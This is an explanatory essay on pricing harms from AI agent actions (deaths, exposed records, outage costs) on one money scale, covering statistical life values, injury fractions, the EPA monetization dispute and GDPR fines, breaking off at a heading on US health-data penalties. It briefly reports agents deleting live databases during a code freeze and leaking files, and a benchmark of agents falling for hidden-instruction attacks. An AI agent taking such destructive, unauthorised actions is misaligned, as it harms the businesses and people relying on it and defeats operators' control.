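# Converting harm to people and data into money to measure the blast radius of AI agent actions

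## Why one scale for unlike harms is wanted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps toward a goal that a person has set. There is no agreed definition, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents that plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps. The model reaches the outside world through tools, which are software that lets it, for example, search the web, edit a file or pay an invoice. An action is one use of such a tool. The harm an agent can do depends heavily on which tools it has. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, a faulty agent with only reasoning tools can mislead its user but cannot act, while one that can transfer cryptocurrency can cause an immediate loss that nobody can reverse.

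The blast radius of an action is the extent of the harm it could do, across everything it touches, if it goes wrong. Software engineering borrowed the term from explosives. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 207 reports of agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files. In 42% of them, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

Two well-known accidents show why the extent of a harm is hard to state. In July 2025, during a freeze that should have prevented any change, an agent made by the company Replit wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a startup whose software runs rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The disruption lasted over 30 hours and halted some clients' business, though PocketOS eventually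 recovered the data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The first accident is naturally measured in records and the second in hours, and no calculation on those two figures can show which was worse.

Classifications of agent harm also include harms that have no common unit. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts harms into five categories, including loss of access to a system, loss of money and corruption of data. Agents that act only through software can also cause bodily harm. One of IMDA's examples is an agent that books medical appointments on the wrong date, which may affect a patient's health. A harm dimension is one kind of harm measured in its own unit, such as expected deaths, records exposed or dollars lost. The blast radius of an action is a list with one entry per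 dimension.

Harm is seldom already measured in money. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) introduces AgentRelBench, a test that compares a company's database before and after an agent has worked on it and grades any unauthorised, irreversible change by severity. The test gives a dollar figure only where the database has a column of prices or costs, which was the case in five of the 20 tasks.

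### A hospital moves a database

In this invented example, a hospital's AI agent has to move the database used to remind patients to take their medicines. It can do this in three ways, each with a 1% chance of failing. The table lists the harm each failure would cause.

| Harm if the move fails | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Records exposed | 40,000 | 120,000 | 5,000 |
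| Outage cost | $200,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |

The fractions of a death are averages. If route A fails, each of 2,000 patients faces an added 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, which gives an average of 2,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.02 deaths per failure. In about 98 out of 100 such failures nobody would die, and in the others nobody could say beforehand which patient would.

No route is worse than another on every row, so the agent cannot rule one out as plainly inferior. Route B has fewer expected deaths and a lower outage cost than A but exposes three times as many records. Route C has the fewest expected deaths and exposed records but is by far the most expensive for the hospital. If the agent picks C over B, it accepts $600,000 more in outage costs if the move fails, in exchange for 0.001 fewer expected deaths and 115,000 fewer exposed records, and somebody has to decide whether that is a good trade.

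### Expected loss, and whose loss it is

Expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. Route A has a 1% chance of a $200,000 outage cost and a 99% chance of none, so its expected outage loss is 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000. Calculated the same way, A's other expected losses are 400 records and 0.0002 deaths.

Formulas for the risk of an agent's action tend to start from this idea. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes a design for software that runs many agents, defines risk as the probability of a harm, times its impact, times the number of assets or people exposed. A complete calculation adds up this product over all the relevant harms. Multiplying by probability makes every entry in the hospital's table smaller but does not change its unit, so the rows cannot be added together until someone has expressed "impact" in a single unit.

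The 1% in the invented example would also be hard to estimate in practice. Khurdi ran nine models through the same tasks repeatedly, for a total of 2,128 runs, and found no task on which a model did damage every time. On one task, the most capable model made an irreversible change without the required approval in 5 of 32 runs. A single test on that task would have had an 84% chance of showing nothing wrong. One clean test is therefore weak evidence that the probability of damage is close to zero, and any error in that probability causes a proportional error in the expected loss.

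An average also doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. A certain loss of $7,000 and a 1% chance of losing $700,000 have the same expected loss, but they differ in tail loss, which is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Over the worst 5% of cases, the tail loss is $7,000 for the certain loss and $140,000 for the gamble.

The harms also fall on different parties. In the hospital's table, the outage cost falls on the hospital, while the deaths and most of the harm from exposed records fall on patients. A hospital that looked only at the bottom row would choose route B, which exposes the most records. Fines and lawsuits shift some of the patients' loss to the hospital, but there is no reason to expect them to shift all of it.

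This gap between the operator's loss and everyone's loss is easy to miss when a figure comes from insurance. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that companies providing agents often disclaim liability for losses from failures, which leaves users uncompensated. They propose pricing and insuring each piece of an agent's work. They price the claimable loss, which is what an insurer would owe under a particular contract after the deductible and up to the limit. Under a contract with a $1 million limit, a $5 million accident counts as $1 million at most, which is the right figure for setting a premium but leaves out at least four fifths of the harm when used to measure blast radius.

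### What an operator does with one figure

The most obvious use of a single scale is to compare options. If each route has one number for its harm, the hospital's agent can choose the route with the lowest number and proceed. This matters if the agent faces hundreds of such choices a day and no committee will review each one.

A single figure also makes it possible to cap the total blast radius of an agent's actions, either for one action or (with complications) over a period. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a scheme for agents that delegate work to other agents, gives each resource a blast-radius score between 0 and 1 and each agent a ceiling. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sets the ceiling as an amount of reserve capital. The system prices every action that has side effects and allows it only if the price fits within the remaining reserve. Otherwise it may substitute a milder action, such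 as a draft for a person to sign.

A third use of a common unit is deciding which agent actions need a person's approval. IMDA describes agents that need approval only at critical steps, "such as deleting a database or making a payment above a predefined amount". The payment rule can set a threshold because payments are already measured in dollars. Without a similar threshold for deletions, a scratch database and a hospital's patient records are treated alike unless somebody adds a rule to distinguish them.

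With a price on both, the operator can apply the test that Xu and colleagues derive, under which a review is warranted when it avoids an expected loss at least as large as its cost. Suppose an engineer's review costs the hospital $800 and halves the chance of failure. Counting only outage costs, the review saves $1,000 on route A, so it is worth doing, but only $500 on route B, so it is not. Because the 120,000 records and the 0.005 deaths have no price, they count as zero in this calculation, and the operator would skip the review on route B, which exposes the most data.

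Xu and colleagues tried their test on 1,000 recorded coding tasks. It sent 18.8% of them to review, while a panel of AI reviewers sent 51.3%, and the tail loss was the same with both, at about $3,100. The recordings are of real agent runs, but the losses are estimates from fixed rules, scaled using publicly reported accidents because no insurer's record of settled claims was available. The reduction in reviews is therefore better supported than the dollar amounts.

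The last use is buying insurance. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Trust* that a premium is the insurer's expected loss plus a loading for capital, administration and profit. Their own scheme for compensating users of agents covers only monetary assets. They call extending it to other assets straightforward but also highly dependent on context and on the person, which suggests it may not be straightforward. Insurers have begun selling cover for AI agent liability anyway. In November, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reported on a policy for small firms that covers what standard policies leave out, as exclusions for AI spread. In August, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) had found companies still unsure who bears liability when an agent's action causes a loss. Whoever is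 liable, insurers pay claims in money, so any harm they agree to cover must at some point be converted into a sum of money.

### Three ways to judge the list

The hospital could convert every entry into money, which is called monetization, and compare the totals. It could set a separate limit for each harm dimension and veto any route that exceeds one, however well that route does on the others. Or it could use a strict ranking, also called a lexicographic rule. For example, it could compare the routes on deaths first, on records only if the deaths are tied, and on money only if the records are tied too.

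These rules can give different answers for the same table. A limit of 50,000 exposed records rules out route B but doesn't rank A against C. A ranking that puts deaths first selects C because of a difference of 0.001 expected deaths, and would still select it if C's outage cost were $70 million.

Pricing harms and adding them up differs because it is compensatory, meaning that a good result on one dimension can offset a bad one on another. The size of the offset depends on the exchange rate, which is the amount of one harm that the scale treats as equal to a unit of another. The best-known exchange rate is the value of a statistical life, which converts small risks of death into money. Some philosophers hold that certain pairs of values are incommensurable, meaning that no such rate exists between them. If they are right about deaths and dollars, the total is meaningless.

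Software for controlling agents does not always add up warning signals, either. *FinHarness* (2026) describes a safety layer for financial agents that computes several signals before each action, including the level of permission involved and whether the action has dangerous parameters. The layer uses the highest signal, so low signals cannot offset a high one.

### Adding without money

Harms can also be added up in units other than money. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), introduces DamageFlow, a benchmark for agents facing attacks such as instructions hidden in a document they read. DamageFlow runs the agent in an isolated copy of an email system or a code repository and records what changed. It then gives the unauthorised changes a Blast Radius Score with four components: how sensitive the resource was, how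 severe the action was, how far the effects spread, and how much recovery would cost. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents both fell for 20% of the attacks, but their scores differed by a factor of 89, so counting successful attacks missed nearly all of the difference between them. That factor depends on how the score weighs its components, so it does not mean that one agent would do 89 times as much harm to a patient or a customer.

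GuardedAct, a system for letting a language model repair failing web services, has a simpler score. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) the blast radius of a repair is a sum over all the services within a set number of links from the one under repair:

B = Σ w(s) · p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability that the repair degrades service s, and w(s) is that service's share of traffic, from 0 to 1. Suppose a hospital used this formula. A busy login page with a weight of 0.9 and a 10% chance of being degraded adds 0.09 to the score. A rarely used alarm service with a weight of 0.05 adds only 0.05, even if the repair is certain to break it. Because the formula weights services by traffic, a small risk to the login page counts for more than the certain loss of the alarm. GuardedAct labels a repair high-risk if its score is in roughly the top third of scores from 50 past incidents.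 This label compares the repair with those incidents but doesn't show how bad any of them were.

Scores like these are good enough for ranking actions, and for a cap if the operator is content to set it by feel. But the operator can't use them to decide whether a repair that scores 0.14 is worth $800 of an engineer's time, or what premium would cover it, because the time and the premium are measured in money. Using money also lets outsiders check the hospital's exchange rates against the sums that regulators, courts and insurers have put on deaths and leaked records for decades, whereas they have no such figures for checking a traffic weight.

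## Pricing death and injury

Economists have been pricing deaths, like those in the hospital's table, for decades. US agencies that write safety rules have to compare the cost of a rule with the deaths it prevents, and they do this using the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is the total that many people would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided.

### From $142 to $14.2 million

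Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying at a dangerous road junction this year. On average one of them will die, because 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1. Suppose also that each would pay up to $142 for a redesign that removes the risk. Together they would pay 100,000 × $142 = $14.2 million, and on average one more of them would survive the year. The VSL in this group is therefore $14.2 million. The choice of a single person is enough to calculate it:

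VSL = payment ÷ reduction in risk = $142 ÷ (1/100,000) = $14.2 million

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the current official value of a statistical life, which the department updates for each new base year, most recently 2025.

The $14.2 million figure is a rate, like a speed in miles per hour, which can describe a two-minute journey. Nobody in the example has agreed to die for that amount, and hardly anyone could pay it to stay alive. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) acknowledges that the name "value of a statistical life" has often caused misunderstanding and keeps it only because researchers already use it.

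Analysts apply the VSL by multiplying it by the number of deaths an action is expected to cause or prevent. The Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of training slides for grant applicants, gives the example of a railway crossing where seven people died in ten years, or 0.7 a year. If a new bridge or underpass prevents all such deaths, the safety benefit is 0.7 × $13.7 million = $9.59 million a year. (The slides use the 2024 value because the department recommends stating all costs and benefits in 2024 dollars.) The project also saves time for the 1,000 cars a day that wait two minutes at the crossing. At $21.80 an hour per person, that time is worth about $403,000 a year. Deaths and traffic delays are as different as the rows of the hospital's table, but the department can add them because the VSL converts deaths into dollars.

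Until the 1970s, analysts priced a death at the victim's expected earnings, which meant the death of a retired patient cost almost nothing. Analysts replaced earnings with willingness to pay because people do not value their families and friends mainly for their wages.

### How researchers find out what people would pay

Small reductions in the risk of death have no market price, so researchers infer one from other choices. The most common source is wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one pays $1,000 more a year and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death. Workers who are just willing to take the riskier job accept $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million per expected death.

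Real jobs also differ in skill, comfort and prospects, so researchers use statistical methods to separate the effect of risk on pay from everything else. Older studies relied on samples of workplace deaths, but a US census now counts every fatal injury at work by industry and occupation. Some studies also follow the same workers as they change jobs, so differences between cautious and bold people do not distort the result. The method still assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are. If they underestimate the danger, the extra pay they ask for is too low, and so is the VSL.

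Researchers also study purchases of safer cars, helmets and smoke detectors, or ask people in surveys what they would pay. Surveys can describe a risk exactly and cover risks that have no market. But the choices are hypothetical, and respondents often fail to offer proportionally more for a larger reduction in risk. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and the same amount to avoid a 2 in 100,000 risk, has a VSL of $10 million by the first answer and $5 million by the second.

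The official US figure comes from wage studies alone. For its 2013 guidance, the Department of Transportation identified 15 that used the census of fatal injuries and kept nine. Their estimates ranged from $7.17 million to $12.84 million in 2012 dollars, with an average of $9.14 million. The six it dropped included two with "implausibly high" results, of $21.65 million and $36.17 million. Including those two would have raised the average by 39%, to about $12.7 million. They may well have been wrong, as one study's author acknowledged that its estimates were very high. But the department dropped no study for being implausibly low, and judging a result implausible requires some prior idea of the answer.

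The department therefore tells analysts to repeat their calculations with a low and a high value. When the main figure was $9.6 million, these were $5.4 million and $13.4 million. The same proportions applied to $14.2 million would give about $8 million and $19.8 million. The department cannot reliably estimate how likely the true value is to fall outside such a range, and warns analysts not to imply that they can.

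Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) argue in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that decades of review and use show the uncertainty to be acceptable for public policy. They point to a review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that covers 277 studies from 49 countries. Their argument is persuasive for a rule whose benefits are ten times its costs, but less so for an agent that makes many decisions in which costs and benefits are close, because a range whose top is two and a half times its bottom will often contain the value at which the decision changes.

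### Updating for prices and incomes

The department does not repeat the studies each year. It adjusts the old average with a formula:

VSL(new) = VSL(old) × (growth in prices) × (growth in real incomes)^ε

Each growth term is the new level divided by the old one. The exponent ε is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1%. From 2012 to 2015, US consumer prices rose by 3.23% and real median weekly earnings by 1.79%. With ε = 1, the VSL for 2015 is $9.14 million × 1.0323 × 1.0179 = $9.6 million, which was the official figure for that year.

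The value of ε is in dispute. The department used 0.55 until 2013, by which time newer studies suggested about 1.4 to 1.6. It settled on 1, partly because those studies compare richer and poorer workers at a single point in time, which may not show how a whole population changes as it gets richer. The choice hardly matters over a few years of slow income growth.

Between 2012 and 2025 the official value rose by 56%, from $9.1 million to $14.2 million, entirely because the formula adjusts it for prices and incomes. The value still rests on nine studies whose results are in dollars of 1997 to 2003. If people have become more or less willing to take risks since then for reasons other than prices and incomes, the current figure does not reflect it.

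### Injuries as fractions of a death

An agent's mistake will usually injure more people than it kills. For instance, IMDA's agent that books appointments on the wrong date might delay treatment for many patients without killing any.

Ideally, researchers would measure how much people would pay to avoid each kind of injury, but most such estimates cover only an average injury that causes a lost day of work. The Department of Transportation therefore prices injuries as fractions of the VSL. It sorts them by severity on a scale used in emergency medicine and multiplies the fraction for each level by the current VSL. The dollar amounts below use a VSL of $14.2 million.

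| Severity | Fraction of VSL | Price per injured person |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 |
| Unsurvivable | 1.000 | $14,200,000 |

Someone with several injuries counts once, at the level of the worst.

The fractions come from quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a unit in which a year of perfect health counts as 1 and a year of poorer health counts as less. Suppose an injury lowers the quality of a person's remaining 40 years by a tenth. The loss is 40 × 0.1 = 4 QALYs out of 40, or 10%, which is close to the fraction for a serious injury. The real calculation also gives later years less weight. The fractions are averages for accidental injuries, so they are a rough guide to the effects of a missed medicine or a late diagnosis.

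These prices are high enough that leaving out injuries can change a result. The hospital's table has no row for injuries. If a failure of route A also exposed each of the 2,000 patients to a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious injury, it would cause an average of 0.2 serious injuries, worth about $298,000, which is slightly more than the price of the deaths on the same route.

### Lives or years of life

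The department uses QALYs only to compare injuries with death, and gives every death the same price. An alternative is to price each year of healthy life. If $14.2 million is the value of 40 remaining years in good health, each year is worth $355,000, ignoring any discount for later years. A death then costs $21.3 million if the person had 60 such years left, and $3.55 million if they had ten.

For a hospital with mostly elderly patients, the choice between pricing each death and pricing the years of life lost matters more than the spread between wage studies. If the patients on route A have ten years left on average, pricing by years cuts the cost of the deaths by three quarters. This method appeals because saving a child saves more years than saving a 90-year-old. But it also puts a lower price on the death of a person whose disability or chronic illness lowers the quality score of each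 year, which many people find unacceptable.

US agencies have mostly avoided setting different prices by age, but in April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products, issued guidance that doubled the VSL for people under 18, to about $26 million. The doubled value was for sensitivity analysis, which checks whether a different assumption changes the result. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

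The commission's main objection was that the evidence was weak. The doubling relied on four survey-based studies, with respondents such as parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida. The studies dealt with deaths from illness, whereas the commission deals with product accidents, and some of the differences they found between children and adults could have been due to chance. The commission also objected that the price of a death would halve on a person's 18th birthday, and that doubling the value could look like a way to inflate the benefits of rules it already favoured. It returned to a single value for all ages.

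These are good reasons to doubt that a child's VSL is exactly twice an adult's. They are weaker evidence that the two are equal, because the studies behind the official adult figure use workers' wages and include no children. The better argument for equality is the practical one that a single value is harder to adjust to get the answer somebody wants. It also avoids the kind of public anger that commenters quoted in the notice recall the Environmental Protection Agency facing in 2003, when it used a lower value for people over 65.

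The Department of Transportation has a sensible compromise for measures that particularly affect infants, disabled passengers or the elderly. Its analysts leave the value of a statistical life (VSL) unchanged and tell the decision-maker which group is affected. An operator could program an agent to do the same, using one price for every patient but alerting staff if an action affects the children's ward.

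### Does the price fit an agent's actions?

Agencies use the VSL to decide how much to spend on making people safer, whereas an operator would use it to decide how much danger an agent may create. Apart from the philosophical objection to pricing life at all, there are three reasons to doubt that the same price is valid for an operator's purpose.

**The VSL prices small risks spread over many people.** Route A fits this description because a failure gives each of 2,000 patients an added 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Suppose instead that an agent changes one patient's dose, and a wrong change has a 1 in 50 chance of killing her. Both failures have 0.02 expected deaths, so the VSL prices each at $284,000. That is $142 per patient on route A, which most people could pay, but the single patient would have to pay the whole $284,000 herself. The department's assumption that willingness to pay rises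 in proportion to risk fails once the payment is a large part of a person's income, so there is no reason to think that $284,000 reflects how she values the risk. She might not accept any sum to take a 1 in 50 risk of death.

An operator should use the VSL only when the largest risk to any one person is small, so it needs to know that risk as well as the expected deaths. The VSL isn't accurate for a 1 in 50 risk, even if nobody knows who the victims will be when the operator sets its rules. Defenders of the VSL can reply that favouring a known patient over unknown ones may lead to more deaths in total. For example, a society that spends without limit to rescue one trapped miner but very little on mine safety will lose more miners. This is a good reason to treat known and unknown victims alike when the risks are similar, but it doesn't justify using the VSL for large risks.

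**It measures what people would pay for safety, but the relevant sum seems to be what they would demand for accepting a risk.** This is because the hospital's agent would be putting the patients at risk, perhaps to save the hospital money, rather than selling them safety. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

The gap may be smaller than it sounds, because the official figure comes from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, which is close to the measure proposed in the objection. Also, for a risk worth $142, few people's answers would depend on what they can afford. But unlike those workers, the patients on route A have no choice about the risk and aren't paid for it. Dangerous jobs also tend to attract people who mind danger less than average, so their extra pay will understate what a typical patient would want. For risks that an agent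 imposes, $14.2 million is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

**The VSL depends on income.** Richer people can pay more to avoid the same risk. If the updating formula were applied across countries, a population with half the real income of the US would have a VSL of $7.1 million with ε = 1, about $9.7 million with ε = 0.55 and about $5.2 million with ε = 1.44. An agent that used such values to divide work between two clinics would send the riskier jobs to the poorer one.

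The department uses one value for everybody in the country, whatever their income. Economists sometimes object that this makes poorer people pay for more safety than they would choose, for instance through higher bus fares. That objection is weak when the hospital saves the money and the patients bear the risk, because a lower value on poorer patients' lives would then permit more danger to them. A single value is also the safer choice for an agent that works in several countries. Using a single value is a decision about fairness, however, so wage studies cannot show that it is correct.

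### When a harm has no price

These doubts are not a good reason for an operator to leave deaths out of the total until better figures exist. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did something similar in January 2026, and the dispute that followed shows the problem with this approach.

In its analysis of a final rule on nitrogen oxide emissions from new gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it would no longer put money values on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, though it would still count the tons of emissions. Nitrogen oxides help to form both pollutants, which cause asthma attacks, heart disease and early deaths. EPA had long priced the deaths that its air rules avoid. It had estimated benefits in the original proposal for this rule, according to *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* in Issues in Science and Technology.

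The result is a total in dollars, with emissions listed separately in tons. The rule tightens limits for some turbines, which costs $19.4 million up to 2032, and loosens them for others, which saves $53.2 million to $106.4 million. The net saving is $33.8 million to $87 million (all at a 3% discount rate). Yearly emissions of nitrogen oxides rise by 41 to 88 tons in 2027 but fall by 15 to 296 tons in 2032. A reader can't tell from these figures whether the effect on health is large enough to matter compared with the savings.

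EPA's stated reason was uncertainty. It argued that single figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that the air is cleaner and the effects of the remaining pollution are harder to establish. It was most critical of a shortcut that multiplies tons of pollution by an average benefit per ton. The criticism is fair because a ton released upwind of a city harms more people than a ton released in a desert, and any flat price per unit of harm has the same weakness.

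Hubbell and Krupnick, of the research institute Resources for the Future, reply that EPA had been publishing ranges and alternative calculations for decades. Hubbell used to lead the EPA team behind the software that produces them. An expert committee that reviewed the software called its estimates "scientifically robust and appropriate for regulatory analyses", according to the Center for Health Decision Science's *Improving Estimates of Air Pollution Health Impacts and Values*. Hubbell and Krupnick also note that EPA still gives dollar figures for the costs to industry, which are uncertain too, and discusses that uncertainty in only six lines. This objection is hard to answer, because if uncertainty is a reason to remove figures from one side of a comparison, it should apply to both.

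The critics' central point is that leaving uncertain benefits out "promotes a false sense that they are zero", as Robinson writes in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*. Robinson, who studies the valuation of health risks at Harvard and sat on the committee that reviewed the software, gives the example of the stricter standard for fine particles that EPA set in 2024. EPA's central estimates for 2032 were about $590 million in costs and over $22 billion in benefits. The benefits would still cover the costs if the estimate were 37 times too high, so zero is a far worse estimate than an uncertain $22 billion.

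An EPA spokeswoman rejected the charge in a statement reported by Carrier Management: "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact." The law partly supports this. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that Congress told EPA to set most air pollution limits without weighing industry's costs against the money value of health. When EPA sets the national air quality standards, it may not consider costs at all. In June 2026 a federal appeals court refused to let EPA abandon the 2024 standard for fine particles (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*), so that standard remains in force even though EPA has stopped pricing its benefits.

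No such law applies to an agent that picks the action with the lowest total. Unless its operator adds a separate rule, a harm without a price has no effect on what it does. For example, the hospital skipped the engineer's $800 review of route B because it saved only $500 in outage costs. At $14.2 million per death, the 0.005 expected deaths per failure add 0.005 × $14.2 million = $71,000 to the cost of a failure. The review halves the 1% chance of failure, so it saves another $355. Its total savings of $855 now exceed its cost, even though the exposed records still count as zero.

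This margin is narrow, and for such cases the Department of Transportation suggests calculating the break-even VSL, at which costs and benefits are equal. For the review of route B, it is $12 million. That is well within the range of $8 million to $19.8 million, so the hospital can't be sure that the deaths alone justify the review. But pricing the deaths at least lets the hospital see that the decision depends on which VSL it uses.

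EPA says it will price these benefits again once its updated models meet "rigorous" standards, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). In May its head, Lee Zeldin, told members of Congress that the agency was working on a new method and wanted a number that its science advisory board supports, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026). The turbine rule took effect in March. A later correction, EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), fixes technical and typographical errors.

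Meanwhile, people outside the agency have been making their own estimates. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the air pollution cost of repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

### The price of the deaths on route A

If route A fails, the expected number of deaths is 0.02, and the price is 0.02 × $14.2 million = $284,000. This equals the total that 2,000 patients would pay if each paid $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Before the agent starts, the move has a 1% chance of failing, so the expected loss is $2,840 from deaths, compared with $2,000 from the outage.

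The price of the deaths per failure ranges from about $160,000 at the low VSL to $396,000 at the high VSL. The outage costs $200,000, so the deaths are the greater loss only when the VSL is above $10 million.

The $284,000 is also an average that no single failure would produce. This part of the loss is zero in about 98 of 100 failures and $14.2 million in nearly all the others. A measure of tail loss has to use those separate outcomes rather than the average.

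The hospital's estimate of the risk is probably the least certain number here. Economists have studied the VSL for decades, but the 1 in 100,000 would have to come from someone's judgement of what happens when patients miss their reminders. If the true risk is 3 in 100,000, the price of the deaths is $852,000, more than twice the price from the original estimate and the highest VSL in the range.

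## Pricing exposed data from fines, damages and surveys

In the next row of the hospital's table, a failure on route A exposes 40,000 records. A record here means the data held on one person, and it is exposed once somebody without permission could read it. An exposed record has no official price comparable to the VSL, but an operator can look for a price in the fines that regulators impose, the compensation that courts award and studies of what people would pay to keep their data private. These prices range from about 20 cents to €10,000 a record, mostly because they measure different things. None of them includes the company's own costs from a leak, such as investigators and lost customers, which are a separate loss.

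### How European authorities calculate a fine

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the European Union's main privacy law. Its Article 83 requires every fine to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and the authority to consider eleven factors. The first covers how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered. Most of the others concern the company's conduct, such as whether it acted on purpose, whether it had broken the law before and how well it cooperated.

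Article 83 also sets two maximum fines. The maximum is €10 million or 2% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is higher, for lower-tier infringements such as failing to secure data properly. It rises to €20 million or 4% for higher-tier infringements such as using data without a legal basis.

National authorities choose a sum below the maximum. To make their choices more alike, they have agreed on a method through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which they coordinate. The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) have five steps:

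1. Identify the conduct and decide whether it is one infringement or several.
2. Set a starting amount based on the tier, the seriousness of the infringement and the company's turnover.
3. Raise or lower it for aggravating and mitigating circumstances.
4. Make sure it stays below the legal maximum.
5. Check that the result is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjust it if not.

The second step sets a starting amount of up to 10% of the maximum for an infringement of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium, and 20% to 100% for high. The authority can then reduce this amount for smaller companies. A company with a turnover of €10 million to €50 million may start from 1.5% to 10% of it, while one with more than €500 million gets no reduction.

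Suppose two companies, one with a turnover of €50 million and the other with €10 billion, each leak 40,000 records. Both infringements are in the higher tier and of medium seriousness. The table gives the smaller company a reduction to 10%, because it is at the top of its turnover band.

| | Turnover of €50 million | Turnover of €10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €20 million | €400 million |
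| Maximum per record | €500 | €10,000 |
| Starting amount before reduction | €2 million to €4 million | €40 million to €80 million |
| Starting amount after reduction | €200,000 to €400,000 | €40 million to €80 million |
| Starting amount per record | €5 to €10 | €1,000 to €2,000 |

Even if both leaks did the same harm to the same people, the larger company's fine would start 200 times higher because its turnover is 200 times higher. Both fines start at 0.4% to 0.8% of turnover. This makes sense for a punishment, since a fine that would ruin the smaller company might be too small to matter to the larger one. But an operator that used these figures as prices would be measuring its own size. If the authority treated the leak purely as a security failure, which is in the lower tier, every amount in the table would halve, even though the harm would be the same.

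Two of the EDPB's examples show that the size of a fine can be a poor measure of harm. In one, a dating app with a turnover of €500,000 sells its customers' sensitive data to data brokers. The seriousness is high, but the reduction for the company's size brings the starting amount down to between €10,000 and €50,000. In the other, a supermarket chain with a turnover of €450 million breaks the rules on how companies must inform people and answer their requests. The seriousness is low, but the fine can start as high as €1.8 million. The EDPB warns that its figures are starting points and not "price tags".

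In a third example, hospital staff who had moved between departments kept access to their old patients' files. At least 20,000 of the hospital's 95,000 files were open to the wrong people, but the hospital found only 16 cases in which somebody had looked. The EDPB rates this as a lower-tier infringement of medium seriousness. The maximum fine is €10 million, and the starting amount is €1 million to €2 million before any reduction for the hospital's size. Depending on which records are counted, that is €62,500 to €125,000 for each case found, €50 to €100 for each file open to the wrong staff, or about €11 to €21 for each file in the hospital. The hospital's table counts exposed records, so €50 to €100 is the comparable figure, but most of those 20,000 patients probably suffered no harm.

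If the hospital is a public body, it may not face a fine, because each EU country decides whether authorities can fine public bodies and by how much. A price based on fines could therefore be zero in one country and millions of euros in another for the same leak.

### Fines that companies have received

Actual fines are usually far below the maximums. The table shows two fines from Ireland's Data Protection Commission and two from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the British version of the GDPR.

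| Company and year | Fine | People affected | Fine per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 (scraped Facebook profiles) | €265 million | 533 million | €0.50 |
| Meta, 2024 (hacked Facebook accounts) | €251 million | 29 million | €8.66 |
| 23andMe, 2025 (genetic testing) | £2.31 million | 155,592 | £14.85 |
| Capita, 2025 (outsourcing and pensions) | £14 million | 6.6 million | £2.12 |

The amount per person depends on who is counted. About 3 million of the 29 million hacked Facebook accounts belonged to people in Europe, and Meta paid about €84 per account if only those are counted. The fines also reflect negotiation. The British regulator first proposed to fine Capita £45 million, or £6.82 per person, but settled for less than a third of that.

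These are also only the cases that ended in a fine. The privacy campaign group noyb calculated in January 2025 that just 1.3% of cases before EU authorities from 2018 to 2023 did so. Those cases include complaints of every kind, so the chance of a fine after a large leak is probably higher. At 1.3%, the smaller company in the worked case, facing €5 to €10 a record, would have an expected fine of roughly 7 to 13 cents a record.

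A low chance of being fined can also make a fine larger than the harm. In the standard economic theory of deterrence, a company takes proper care only if its expected fine equals the harm it causes:

fine = harm ÷ probability of being fined

If a leak does €5 of harm per record and the chance of a fine is 1.3%, the fine should be €5 ÷ 0.013 = €385 per record. Using that fine as a measure of harm would overstate the harm by a factor of 77. But the EDPB's method doesn't use this probability, so an operator can't recover the harm by multiplying a real fine by the chance of being fined.

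### US penalties for leaking health data

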